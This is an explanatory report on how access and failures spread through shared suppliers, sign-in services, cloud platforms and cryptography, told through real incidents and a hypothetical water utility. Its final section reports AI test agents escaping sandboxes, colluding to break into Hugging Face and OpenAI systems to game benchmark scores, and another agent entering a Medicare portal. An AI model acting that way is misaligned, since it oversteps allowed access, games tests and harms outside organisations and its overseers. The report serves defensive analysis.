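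Podewils speaks for European manufacturers, which would benefit from restrictions on their competitors, but the 10 GW figure is plausible because the continental grid keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of about 3 GW. The effect would depend on the weather, the time of day, since solar inverters produce nothing at night, and how many inverters responded to the command at the same moment.

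DW also reports that there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. However, Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, apparently during a commercial dispute. This is evidence that a manufacturer's channel can carry commands that stop equipment, though the number of inverters affected was unclear and the grid kept running.

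The trade association SolarPower Europe (2025) points out that many solar installations are too small to count as critical infrastructure and their "operators" are often homeowners. Installers and manufacturers increasingly have remote access to these installations, but do not face the requirements that apply to a power company.

Governments have chosen different remedies:

- The European Commission adopted guidance in April 2026 that bars EU-funded projects from using inverters from "high-risk" countries. It took effect for grid-connected projects in November. Abnett and colleagues note that it leaves more than 200 GW of installed Chinese-made capacity untouched.
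- Lithuania has blocked Chinese suppliers' remote access to control systems, which also deals with equipment already in place.
- In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission restricted new models of foreign-made inverters. Its original definition covered devices with components for remote communication or control, according to the law firm Steptoe. Less than a month later the agency covered far fewer inverters but tightened the rules for those that remained, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (2026) reports.

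An article in pv magazine (2026) argues that a ban would do little for security, because attackers use the weakest route and the inverter's origin no longer matters once they are inside a solar plant. The attack on Polish wind and solar farms supports this, since the intruders got in through remote-access equipment. But the argument doesn't cover a manufacturer that acts against its customers, or one whose government orders it to.

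The manufacturer's country of origin matters even less when the threat is a compromised AI. An AI that took over a European manufacturer's cloud service would have the same control over the inverters as one that took over a Chinese manufacturer's. Lithuania's approach of blocking remote access would protect against this better than changing suppliers, provided it covered every manufacturer.

An intruder could use the inverters to cause a blackout, but would not gain control of the grid company's own systems that way.

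### What each safeguard would have changed

A supplier can digitally sign an update so that the customer's computer can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. Signing would have stopped none of the four incidents that involved a supplier's channel. SolarWinds itself signed the altered version of Orion. The NotPetya attackers seem to have obtained M.E.Doc's signing keys as well as its update servers, according to *NotPetya*, an entry in the catalogue of such attacks kept by CNCF, an open-source software foundation. The Kaseya intruders sent commands from the providers' real servers, and CrowdStrike issued the faulty file itself.

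Signing updates is still worthwhile because it blocks an intruder who tampers with an update on its way to the customer, though these failed attacks rarely make the news. It works only while the cryptography remains sound. To catch a case like SolarWinds, a supplier can build each update on several separate systems and compare the results, as SolarWinds started to do afterwards. An intruder would then have to make the same change on every system to avoid detection.

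**Staged release** would have helped most in the CrowdStrike accident. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped there. It would have helped much less against SolarWinds or NotPetya, because staging catches only problems that somebody notices before the next stage begins. The altered Orion software went unnoticed for about nine months, and M.E.Doc's backdoor for over ten weeks.

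The early fixes for large PHP hosts were also a kind of staging, but they carried a risk that the CrowdStrike case lacks. Everyone who has to wait for a security fix remains exposed, and the details may leak. Constantin reports that Matt Suiche, a researcher at the startup Tolmo, told CNBC his team had built a working PHP attack in less than a day. If AI makes this speed normal, suppliers will have only hours to take an urgent fix from the first stage to the last.

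**Limited privileges.** A customer can restrict what a supplier's software may do once it is installed. This would have made the largest difference overall:

- NotPetya would have done far less damage at Maersk if the accounting computer in Odesa had been unable to reach the rest of the company, and if administrators' passwords had worked on fewer machines.
- Blocking outgoing connections did protect some Orion users.
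- CrowdStrike's bad file might have stopped one program instead of the whole computer if the software had run outside the kernel.
- A remote management tool needs broad powers, so limits are harder to set, but a provider could require a second person's approval before a command goes to many customers at once. That would have slowed the Kaseya attack only if the intruders could not switch the requirement off from the same server.

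If customers had controlled when CrowdStrike's settings files were installed, those who delayed them by even two hours would have avoided the fault. But delay is the wrong choice when an update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. Microsoft had released a fix for one of NotPetya's two methods more than three months before the attack began, and some victims had still not installed it.

Alder Falls could settle this by setting different rules for different computers. Its public web server should get urgent security fixes within hours. The computers that run the pumps can usually wait until someone has tested an update on a spare machine, as long as nobody can reach them from the internet. The utility can also keep the PLC contractor's connection switched off until the contractor calls to ask for it. If intruders took over the contractor's management server, they could then reach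 only the towns that had left their connections on.

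## Sign-in services, cloud platforms and shared cryptography

Alder Falls can keep the PLC contractor's connection switched off between visits, but not the town's sign-in service, which staff need every morning to open email and the billing system. Many organisations rent their sign-in services from the same few cloud companies. In 2023 and 2025, intruders used stolen keys and tokens to enter organisations that had little in common except a supplier.

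### How one sign-in opens many systems

Suppose a clerk at Alder Falls wants to use the billing system.

1. The billing system holds no passwords, so it sends the clerk's browser to the sign-in service.
2. The sign-in service asks for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a physical security key.
3. The service issues a token, a short digital message that states who the clerk is, which system the token is for and when it expires. It signs the token with a secret signing key.
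4. The browser passes the token to the billing system, which uses a matching public key to check the signature. If the signature and the other details are valid, the clerk gets in.
5. When the clerk opens the maintenance schedule, the sign-in service issues another token without asking for the password again.

This is mostly good for security. The billing system never receives the clerk's password, so it can't leak it, and when the clerk leaves, the town closes one account instead of ten. But most tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief with the clerk's token can act as the clerk until it expires. Stealing the signing key is worse, because the thief can then create new tokens in anyone's name.

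Programs use tokens too. If the clerk lets a calendar program read the town's email, the email service gives the program its own token. The service usually adds a refresh token, which the program can use to get new tokens for months without involving the clerk.

Accounts used by software are harder to monitor than those used by people. A clerk who signs in from another country at 3 a.m. stands out, but a program runs at all hours, often from a cloud company's addresses, and may copy thousands of records in a night as part of its job. There is no user to tap a security key or report an unfamiliar sign-in. Staff may have forgotten who set up the account, and they hesitate to change its password in case something stops working. The one advantage for defenders is that the account's activity is regular, so a change can be obvious to anyone who has recorded the usual pattern.

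### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the fullest account, links the intruders to the Chinese state. The victims included the US State and Commerce departments, foreign government bodies, think tanks and educational institutions. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

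Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for its consumer services and should have retired it in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process led to a large cloud outage. No alarm warned staff that the old key still worked.

A second fault made the key work on organisations' accounts as well as consumers'. Microsoft had started publishing the public keys for its consumer and business services in one place, but had not properly updated its token-checking software to distinguish between the two sets of keys. Business email therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The board concluded that the intruders could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Some other Microsoft applications, and other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft's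 sign-in, would also have accepted the forged tokens.

Microsoft believes that the intruders used the key only on email and chose few victims partly to avoid detection. They could therefore have reached far more than the 22 organisations they targeted.

The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed because the forged tokens carried a valid signature. The department's security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes, such as by an unfamiliar program. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, so the discovery on 15 and 16 June also depended on someone taking the alerts seriously.

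The Commerce Department had no licence for the premium log and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. Commerce could not check for itself because nobody had kept the detailed records. CISA found that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the premium log. Any customer with the log and the staff to study it could in principle have caught them, but few customers had both.

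Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, and the intruders almost immediately began sending phishing emails to the same victims to regain access. By the time of the board's report in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the intruders had a quantum computer capable of breaking public-key cryptography. Its leading theory involves an engineer's account that the same group had compromised in 2021. The group had broken into the engineer's laptop before Microsoft bought the engineer's company, and then used the laptop to capture a token for Microsoft's network. In this earlier intrusion, access spread from one company to another, though nobody has found direct evidence connecting it to the key.

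### Salesloft Drift

The American company Salesloft runs Drift, an AI chatbot for corporate websites. Drift connects to its customers' other services, such as Salesforce, which stores their sales and support records. Drift held a token for each connection.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders accessed its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The intruders used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports that Google's investigators knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

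Krebs on Security (2025) reports Google's finding that the thefts involved no flaw in Salesforce's platform. Salesforce accepted Drift's tokens because its customers had told it to. Strong passwords and security keys did not protect the customers, because the intruders never had to sign in as a person.

Control of one supplier gave the intruders access to hundreds of organisations, but only to the parts connected to Drift. For example, Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that the intruders opened a small number of mailboxes in Google's email service, all of which used a Drift email feature.

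The stolen records could have given the intruders access to other systems, because people often paste passwords into support requests. Google said that the intruders searched the data for credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the copied data and replaced them all. There is no public evidence that the intruders went on to control any essential service.

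On 20 August, Salesloft told customers about a security issue and asked them to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce. It did not mention stolen tokens, and Google did not warn the public until 26 August, eight days after the main thefts had ended. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google later advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. To follow that advice, a customer needed a list of everything it had ever connected to Drift, and many probably did not have one.

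### Two cloud outages

Every service worked normally while the Microsoft and Drift intruders had access. During two outages in the autumn of 2025, services failed in many sectors, but nobody gained control of anything.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had an outage of about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automatic system that maintains internet addresses for a database service in Northern Virginia. One copy of a program installed an outdated address record, and another copy then deleted that record as too old, which left the database with no address. AWS restored the address in under three hours, but many of its other services depended on the database and took until the following afternoon to clear their backlogs.

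Customers of British banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and people who rang call centres that used AWS heard busy tones. For about an hour and a half, many AWS customers, including some whose systems were in other parts of the world, could not sign in to manage their systems. Rented computers that were already running kept running.

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other organisations' websites. On 18 November 2025, its engineers were changing a database so that queries would run under individual users' accounts instead of one shared system account, to make permissions easier to control. The change accidentally doubled the size of a file that goes to every machine in Cloudflare's network (Cloudflare, 2025). The file then exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Engineers at first suspected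 an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's computers, happened to fail at the same time.

Cloudflare also provides a sign-in product that checks users before they reach a customer's applications. Most new sign-ins failed for nearly two hours, but anyone who had already signed in stayed signed in. The product was designed to refuse entry when it could not complete a check, so each failed attempt ended at an error page and never reached the application.

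An outage can still help an intruder later if staff set up temporary workarounds. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for Cloudflare's customers, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices and whether anyone had set up new connections or supplier accounts "just for now". If a manager at Alder Falls arranged temporary remote access during such an outage and then forgot about it, the plant would have the kind of unrecorded connection that CISA warned utilities about in July 2026.

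### What concentration figures show

About 20.5% of all websites used Cloudflare in this way in December 2025, according to ilert's *Cloudflare*. The figure gives a rough idea of how many websites one fault at Cloudflare could disrupt. It counts a hobby blog and a hospital's appointments page equally, and it leaves out PLCs and other equipment that has no website.

Market shares also don't show dependencies inside a provider. An AWS customer that ran everything in Europe might still have been unable to sign in because AWS handled part of the sign-in process in Virginia. Two competing suppliers can also both depend on a third, which their market shares wouldn't show.

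How far stolen access can spread depends more on how a provider divides up its keys than on its market share. Suppose one provider serves 60% of a country's water utilities and gives each its own signing key, while a smaller provider serves 10% and uses one key for all of them. One key stolen from the larger provider gives access to a single utility, while the smaller provider's key gives access to a tenth of the country's water utilities. Separate keys do not remove all the risk, because some of the larger provider's staff and maintenance tools may be able to reach every customer.

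Splitting the market among many small providers would make each outage smaller, but small providers may be easier to break into, and Alder Falls could not run its own sign-in service as well as a good cloud company does. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that CISA check every year which protections the major providers use for keys and tokens, and publish the results. A utility could judge the risk of intrusion much better from those results than from a provider's market share.

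### Cryptography used in every sector

Every signature check described so far relies on public-key cryptography. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody should be able to work out the secret key from it. Similar methods protect software updates and remote connections. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto (2026) gives uses that range from bank logins to a city's electrical grid.

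If someone found a practical way to calculate secret keys, they could forge sign-in tokens as the Microsoft intruders did, but without stealing a key. This weakness would be very widely shared, since a bank and a waterworks with no common supplier may still use the same algorithm. The attacker would still need a connection to each system, so they could not use a forged signature to open a valve controlled by a PLC that no outside network can reach. They would also have to forge a token for an account with useful permissions.

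AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in late 2026. The one closest to practical use concerns RSA, a long-established method whose strength depends on key length. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures and recover secret keys when the keys are 1,024 bits long. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Standards bodies rejected the shorter keys years ago, but industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, so old keys are more likely to survive in a plant than in a modern sign-in service.

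The other published result concerns lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack, found by one of its models, on some lattice problems of the type these standards use. CIRG, a group of outside cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the actual standards, far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already well beyond practical reach.

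The attack matters because it changes how much protection a larger key would add. If the work an attack requires grows like 2ⁿ, where n measures the size of the problem, raising n from 1,024 to 2,048 doubles that work 1,024 times. The new attack is quasi-polynomial, meaning the work grows like 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ, for some constant c. If c were 2, with logarithms to base 2, the same increase in n would raise the exponent from 10² to 11², doubling the work only 21 times. These values are only illustrative. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will ever reduce the work needed to break the standards.

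The US government's warning two days later seems to concern something else. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* says AI companies have disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. (ONCD is the White House cyber office.) The agencies did not name the algorithms, and outside experts have been guessing which ones they are since.

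The official advice is to move to the post-quantum standards faster. NIST (2026) remains confident in those standards after assessing Anthropic's results, and wants organisations to start with their most critical systems. CIRG also recommends continuing the move, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack requires. It encourages organisations to combine methods based on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace a method quickly.

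An executive order from June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish the move. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports earlier deadlines for the most important systems: 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures. It also reports that the NSA suggests longer versions of existing methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

One reason for the hurry is that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later. These recordings seriously threaten secrets but are less useful for gaining control, because any token in an old recording will have expired, though a password that nobody has changed will still work. Operators of physical equipment should probably worry more about signatures, since someone who can forge them could issue false updates. A device whose method for checking signatures is built in at the factory may need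 replacing, which takes years to plan and pay for.

Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed migration could take important systems down. The Cloudflare outage supports that concern, since it began with a routine security improvement. Alder Falls depends mostly on its suppliers for the migration, but it can list the equipment that uses cryptography and require that new equipment support changing its cryptographic method.

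### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

The Cyber Safety Review Board asked the major American cloud companies how they protect keys and tokens. At least one of them was already using each safeguard the Board later recommended.

Making credentials expire sooner limits how long an intruder can use a stolen one. The stolen Microsoft key was seven years old. If Microsoft had automatically replaced its keys every month, the intruders would have had to keep stealing new ones. But short lifetimes can cause outages. During the AWS failure, credentials on some database machines expired and could not be renewed. Software tried to replace the machines, which AWS could not do at the time, and engineers did not restore the last of these databases until the next morning. A control room therefore needs credentials that last longer than a likely outage, or a second way to sign in. Short lifetimes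 also hinder an AI intruder less than a human one, because an AI can do a great deal in an hour.

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can reach, however fast it moves. The board recommends separate keys for each customer where possible. With separate keys, the intruders who breached Microsoft would have had to steal at least 22 of them to reach the same organisations. Oracle's cloud already gives every customer its own pair of keys, and AWS has a method that makes each signed request valid for only one action.

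A provider can also make keys harder to steal and stolen tokens less useful. A hardware security module is a sealed device that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the attached computer can still request signatures, but only until defenders remove the intruder. The board accepts that these devices may not suit the largest systems, but still wants providers to isolate their keys. Providers can also tie each token to one session or request, so a copied token is useless elsewhere. That would have made the Drift tokens less useful to the thieves, but it would not have stopped the Microsoft intruders, who made their own tokens.

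Google defends better against forgery by relying as much as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token fails because it has no record. The board notes that this defence does not work for other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's sign-in.

Administrators should use one account for email and another, on a different computer, for changing permissions. Then an intruder who gets into the email account of the person who runs the town's sign-in service does not gain control of the service. The lack of this separation helped NotPetya spread.

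For the pumps, it matters even more whether the control room accepts the town's sign-in tokens at all. If it keeps its own accounts, a forged office token won't work there, and operators can still sign in when the cloud fails. During the AWS outage, customers in other regions could keep using the database if they had accounts inside it, but not if they relied on AWS's central identity service. But someone has to remember to close the extra accounts when staff leave.

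Defenders can cancel a stolen credential, but that alone may not end the intruders' access. When Microsoft cancelled a stolen key, it also had to clear stored copies from other systems, because cancelling the key did not remove everything the intruders had derived from it. Cloudflare's outage showed that open sessions can continue when the sign-in service stops, so a utility that closes an intruder's account must end the intruder's sessions too. After the key was cancelled, Microsoft knew that any attempt to use it was hostile, which helped it trace what the intruders had done.

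Microsoft cancelled the key eight days after the State Department's first call. That would be too slow against an intruder as fast as the AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory, which needed only minutes. Only automatic cancellation could keep up, but it would sometimes act on false alarms like those "Big Yellow Taxi" raised. Alder Falls can accept that risk for the scheduling agent, because a day without a new maintenance schedule does little harm. Locking out the control-room operators by mistake could be much worse, so a person should confirm the alarm before anyone cancels their credentials.

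## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

Human intruders or accidents caused nearly all the incidents described so far. In 2026, AI agents also broke into organisations without anyone telling them to. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Neither case involved pumps or power lines, but the July agents relied on connections that utilities also have, mainly credentials and shared services.

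Three first-hand accounts cover the July incident. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

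### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work so that it could see the models' full ability. Each agent was given a target program and told to break into it through one specified flaw. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its safeguards on.

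Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to earn a passing score. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to test the limits of its sandbox.

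Ordinary office work can also include tasks that are impossible. In May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files it could not open, and it tried to reach the internet to get them. At Alder Falls, a moved file or an expired password could put the scheduling agent in the same position.

### Two months of warnings

The sandboxes in these tests had no direct internet connection. To install software, agents used a package server, which OpenAI ran to supply approved programs. Many sandboxes shared this server, and they all signed in to it with the same credential. OpenAI lists a series of events in which the server's role became clearer:

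- 8 May: The agent with the spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the server and failed.
- 26 May: Other agents succeeded. At about the same time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access.
- 26 June: Agents gained administrator control of the server.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
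- 5 July: The server had failed the night before under the agents' activity. Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- 7 July: With a rebuilt server and no shared credential, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.

Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times for this incident are UTC). OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how much the agents were communicating with one another.

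The rebuild closed the flaws that responders knew about, but sandboxes could still contact the server, and the server could still contact the outside world. The same was true after each repair. Between May and July, agents used at least four flaws in this product, several of them previously unknown to its manufacturer. The private mobile network in Poland had a similar weakness. In both cases, isolated systems shared a service that intruders used to get from one side to the other.

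### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The agents crossed several boundaries in July, and a different kind of link carried them across each one.

| Boundary | What carried access | Barrier that failed | Barrier that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to the machine around it | Control of the test environment | The sandbox's isolation | Network controls blocked a direct route to the internet |
| OpenAI's test network to the internet | The shared package server | Limits on what the server would fetch | None reported |
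| Internet to other people's accounts | Credentials exposed online | The credentials still worked | The services behind the accounts |
| Internet to a rented sandbox at Modal | An interface open to anyone | No sign-in was in place | Modal's separation between customers |
| Hugging Face user account to production servers | Uploaded data | Separation between users' data and the servers' own code | None reported |
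| One Hugging Face server to others | Credentials stored on the servers | Limits on what those credentials could open | Published software stayed clean |
| Package server to OpenAI's wider research systems | A stolen signing key, stored credentials and a publicly known flaw | The key still worked and the flaw was unpatched | None reported |

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, as intended, but the agent got around them through the package server, which was allowed to fetch things from outside.

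The agents found credentials on the open internet that people had published by mistake. On 9 July they obtained one for a user's account at a service that OpenAI identifies only as Organization 1, and used the account to store files. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and passed them to other agents.

The agents also needed somewhere to run programs outside OpenAI. A customer of the cloud company Modal had set up a sandbox where anyone on the internet could run code, according to Modal's chief technology officer, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents took over the sandbox and used it as a relay. Modal's own platform was not affected.

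Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. Flaws in this processing allowed agents to run code on the servers, although a user's credential should not give anyone control of them. The first agent ran code there at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July. Within 13 hours, agents had administrator-level access in several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging.

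This step complicates the distinction between data and commands, which is useful for judging a coupling. The upload link was meant to carry only data, but it also carried commands because the software at the receiving end could not separate the two. A utility that lets customers or contractors upload files has the same type of link. Its exposure depends heavily on which machine opens those files and what credentials are stored on that machine.

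The agents moved further mostly by using credentials they found on machines they had already entered. One credential belonged to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's server groups, and an agent used it to see about 54 destinations. Some limits on permissions worked. An agent that obtained one server's temporary credential could read that server's records, but the system refused its broader requests.

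The agents also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face verified that its published software was clean and found no tampering with public models or datasets. Keeping the published files intact was probably the most important protection for everyone else, because many organisations download models and programs from Hugging Face. An altered release could have given the agents access to those organisations' systems, as altered Orion updates gave attackers access to SolarWinds's customers.

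### How many agents and how fast

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work in isolation. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. When it began, 533 agents had been in contact with others for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task but joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group get passing scores and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

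With so many agents searching, only one had to succeed. A single agent found the 14 exposed credentials, and hundreds could then use them.

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, covering four and a half days from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which peak at 7,677 on 11 July, an average of about five a minute. The agents spent about two and a half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's timeline, extracted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

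The attack had begun to fade before Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. A large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, had ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. The agents had also found little that helped with their scores. It is therefore hard to say how far they would have gone if they had kept running and Hugging Face had held something useful to them.

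### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security alerts, was the first to notice the intrusion, from several signals taken together. Its staff then wanted AI to help analyse the attackers' logs, but the commercial models they tried refused because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They instead ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the company's own computers. This let them finish the analysis in hours instead of days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident. A small water utility could not easily do that itself, but it could ask whether the firm it would call in an emergency has one.

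On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's investigation began two days later, after an alert about something else. On 19 July, agents had regained administrator control of the package server, using a signing key that other agents had stolen six days earlier and left where it could be read. Agents also used a publicly known flaw to take over the machine the server ran on. From there they reached other parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, including some of its cloud systems.

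The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a server. Five and a half hours would be a good response time against most human intruders, but in this case much of the damage happened after the alert.

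On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at Organization 1. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and this confirmation connected the two cases. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Neither company could have worked out the whole route alone. Two utilities would have the same problem if access spread from one to the other, so they need to know in advance whom to call.

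OpenAI has since tightened security on its research networks and extended the automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning. It estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an alert helps only if the person who receives it has the authority to stop the work and is willing to use it. The alert of 27 June reached the right people, who let the test continue.

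### Where the accounts differ

The reports agree on the route the agents took but not entirely on their motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since many were already sure that their task had no solution. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 22% of the tasks, while the benchmark's creators, whom METR cites, estimate that 30% to 40% are impossible.

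It is also unclear whether the agents broke into the sandbox at Modal. OpenAI writes that an agent exploited the customer's application, whereas Modal's chief technology officer describes an interface that anyone could use. Both say that it required no sign-in, so the two accounts may differ mostly in wording.

Hugging Face's July disclosure mentions access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. This is less serious than what OpenAI's report describes, but Hugging Face wrote the disclosure within days of the attack, before it had finished its assessment.

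METR's work has several limits that matter here:

- OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR read date from 7 July or later. The warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were out of scope, so OpenAI is the only source for most of what is known about them.
- METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. It was also not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response.
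- OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information. METR writes that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.
- There were about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them extremely long, so the investigators relied on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

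The counts of 1,200 and 700 are therefore good estimates rather than exact totals. The sequence of boundaries is more certain, because the same credentials and outside account appear in both Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records.

### How much of this was spread

The agents first connected to the internet on 8 July and were running code at Hugging Face less than four days later. On the way, they used systems or accounts belonging to a Modal customer and a user of Organization 1. No person directed this spread across organisations.

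But the agents entered Hugging Face much as an outside attacker would, not through any special connection between it and OpenAI. Anyone on the internet could have found the exposed credentials and uploaded the same data. OpenAI's test network gave the agents computing power and, through the package server, a way out. Access spread in the strict sense inside each company, from the sandboxes to the package server at OpenAI and from one server to many at Hugging Face.

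A utility could not have kept such agents out just by cutting its links to AI companies, because an agent that escapes anywhere can reach everything exposed to the internet. What it can do next depends on which credentials it finds and how much access each one gives.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was much smaller, and the agent crossed only one boundary. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost a hundred pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament.

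In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then got into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

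The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, or of any continuing access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said no personal information was believed to be involved. However, he warned that the incident might have affected other government systems, according to The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026).

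Nothing spread from one organisation to another. The agent approached two agencies separately over the internet. It got past the barrier at only one, and neither agency gave it a route to the other. The incident resembles the July one in how the agent behaved. When it could not get what it needed for an ordinary task by permitted means, it looked for another way in.

The delay in finding out was much longer than at Hugging Face:

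- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- 11 September: Staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of that inbox.
- 15 September: The agency confirmed that the flaw was real.
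- 24 September: Albanese announced the breach.

The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email. The released correspondence shows no sign that Services Australia knew about it before reading OpenAI's message. Most utilities are probably closer to Services Australia than to Hugging Face in their ability to notice an intruder. The cheapest improvement is an email address for security warnings that somebody checks every day, including weekends, and a phone number for urgent ones.

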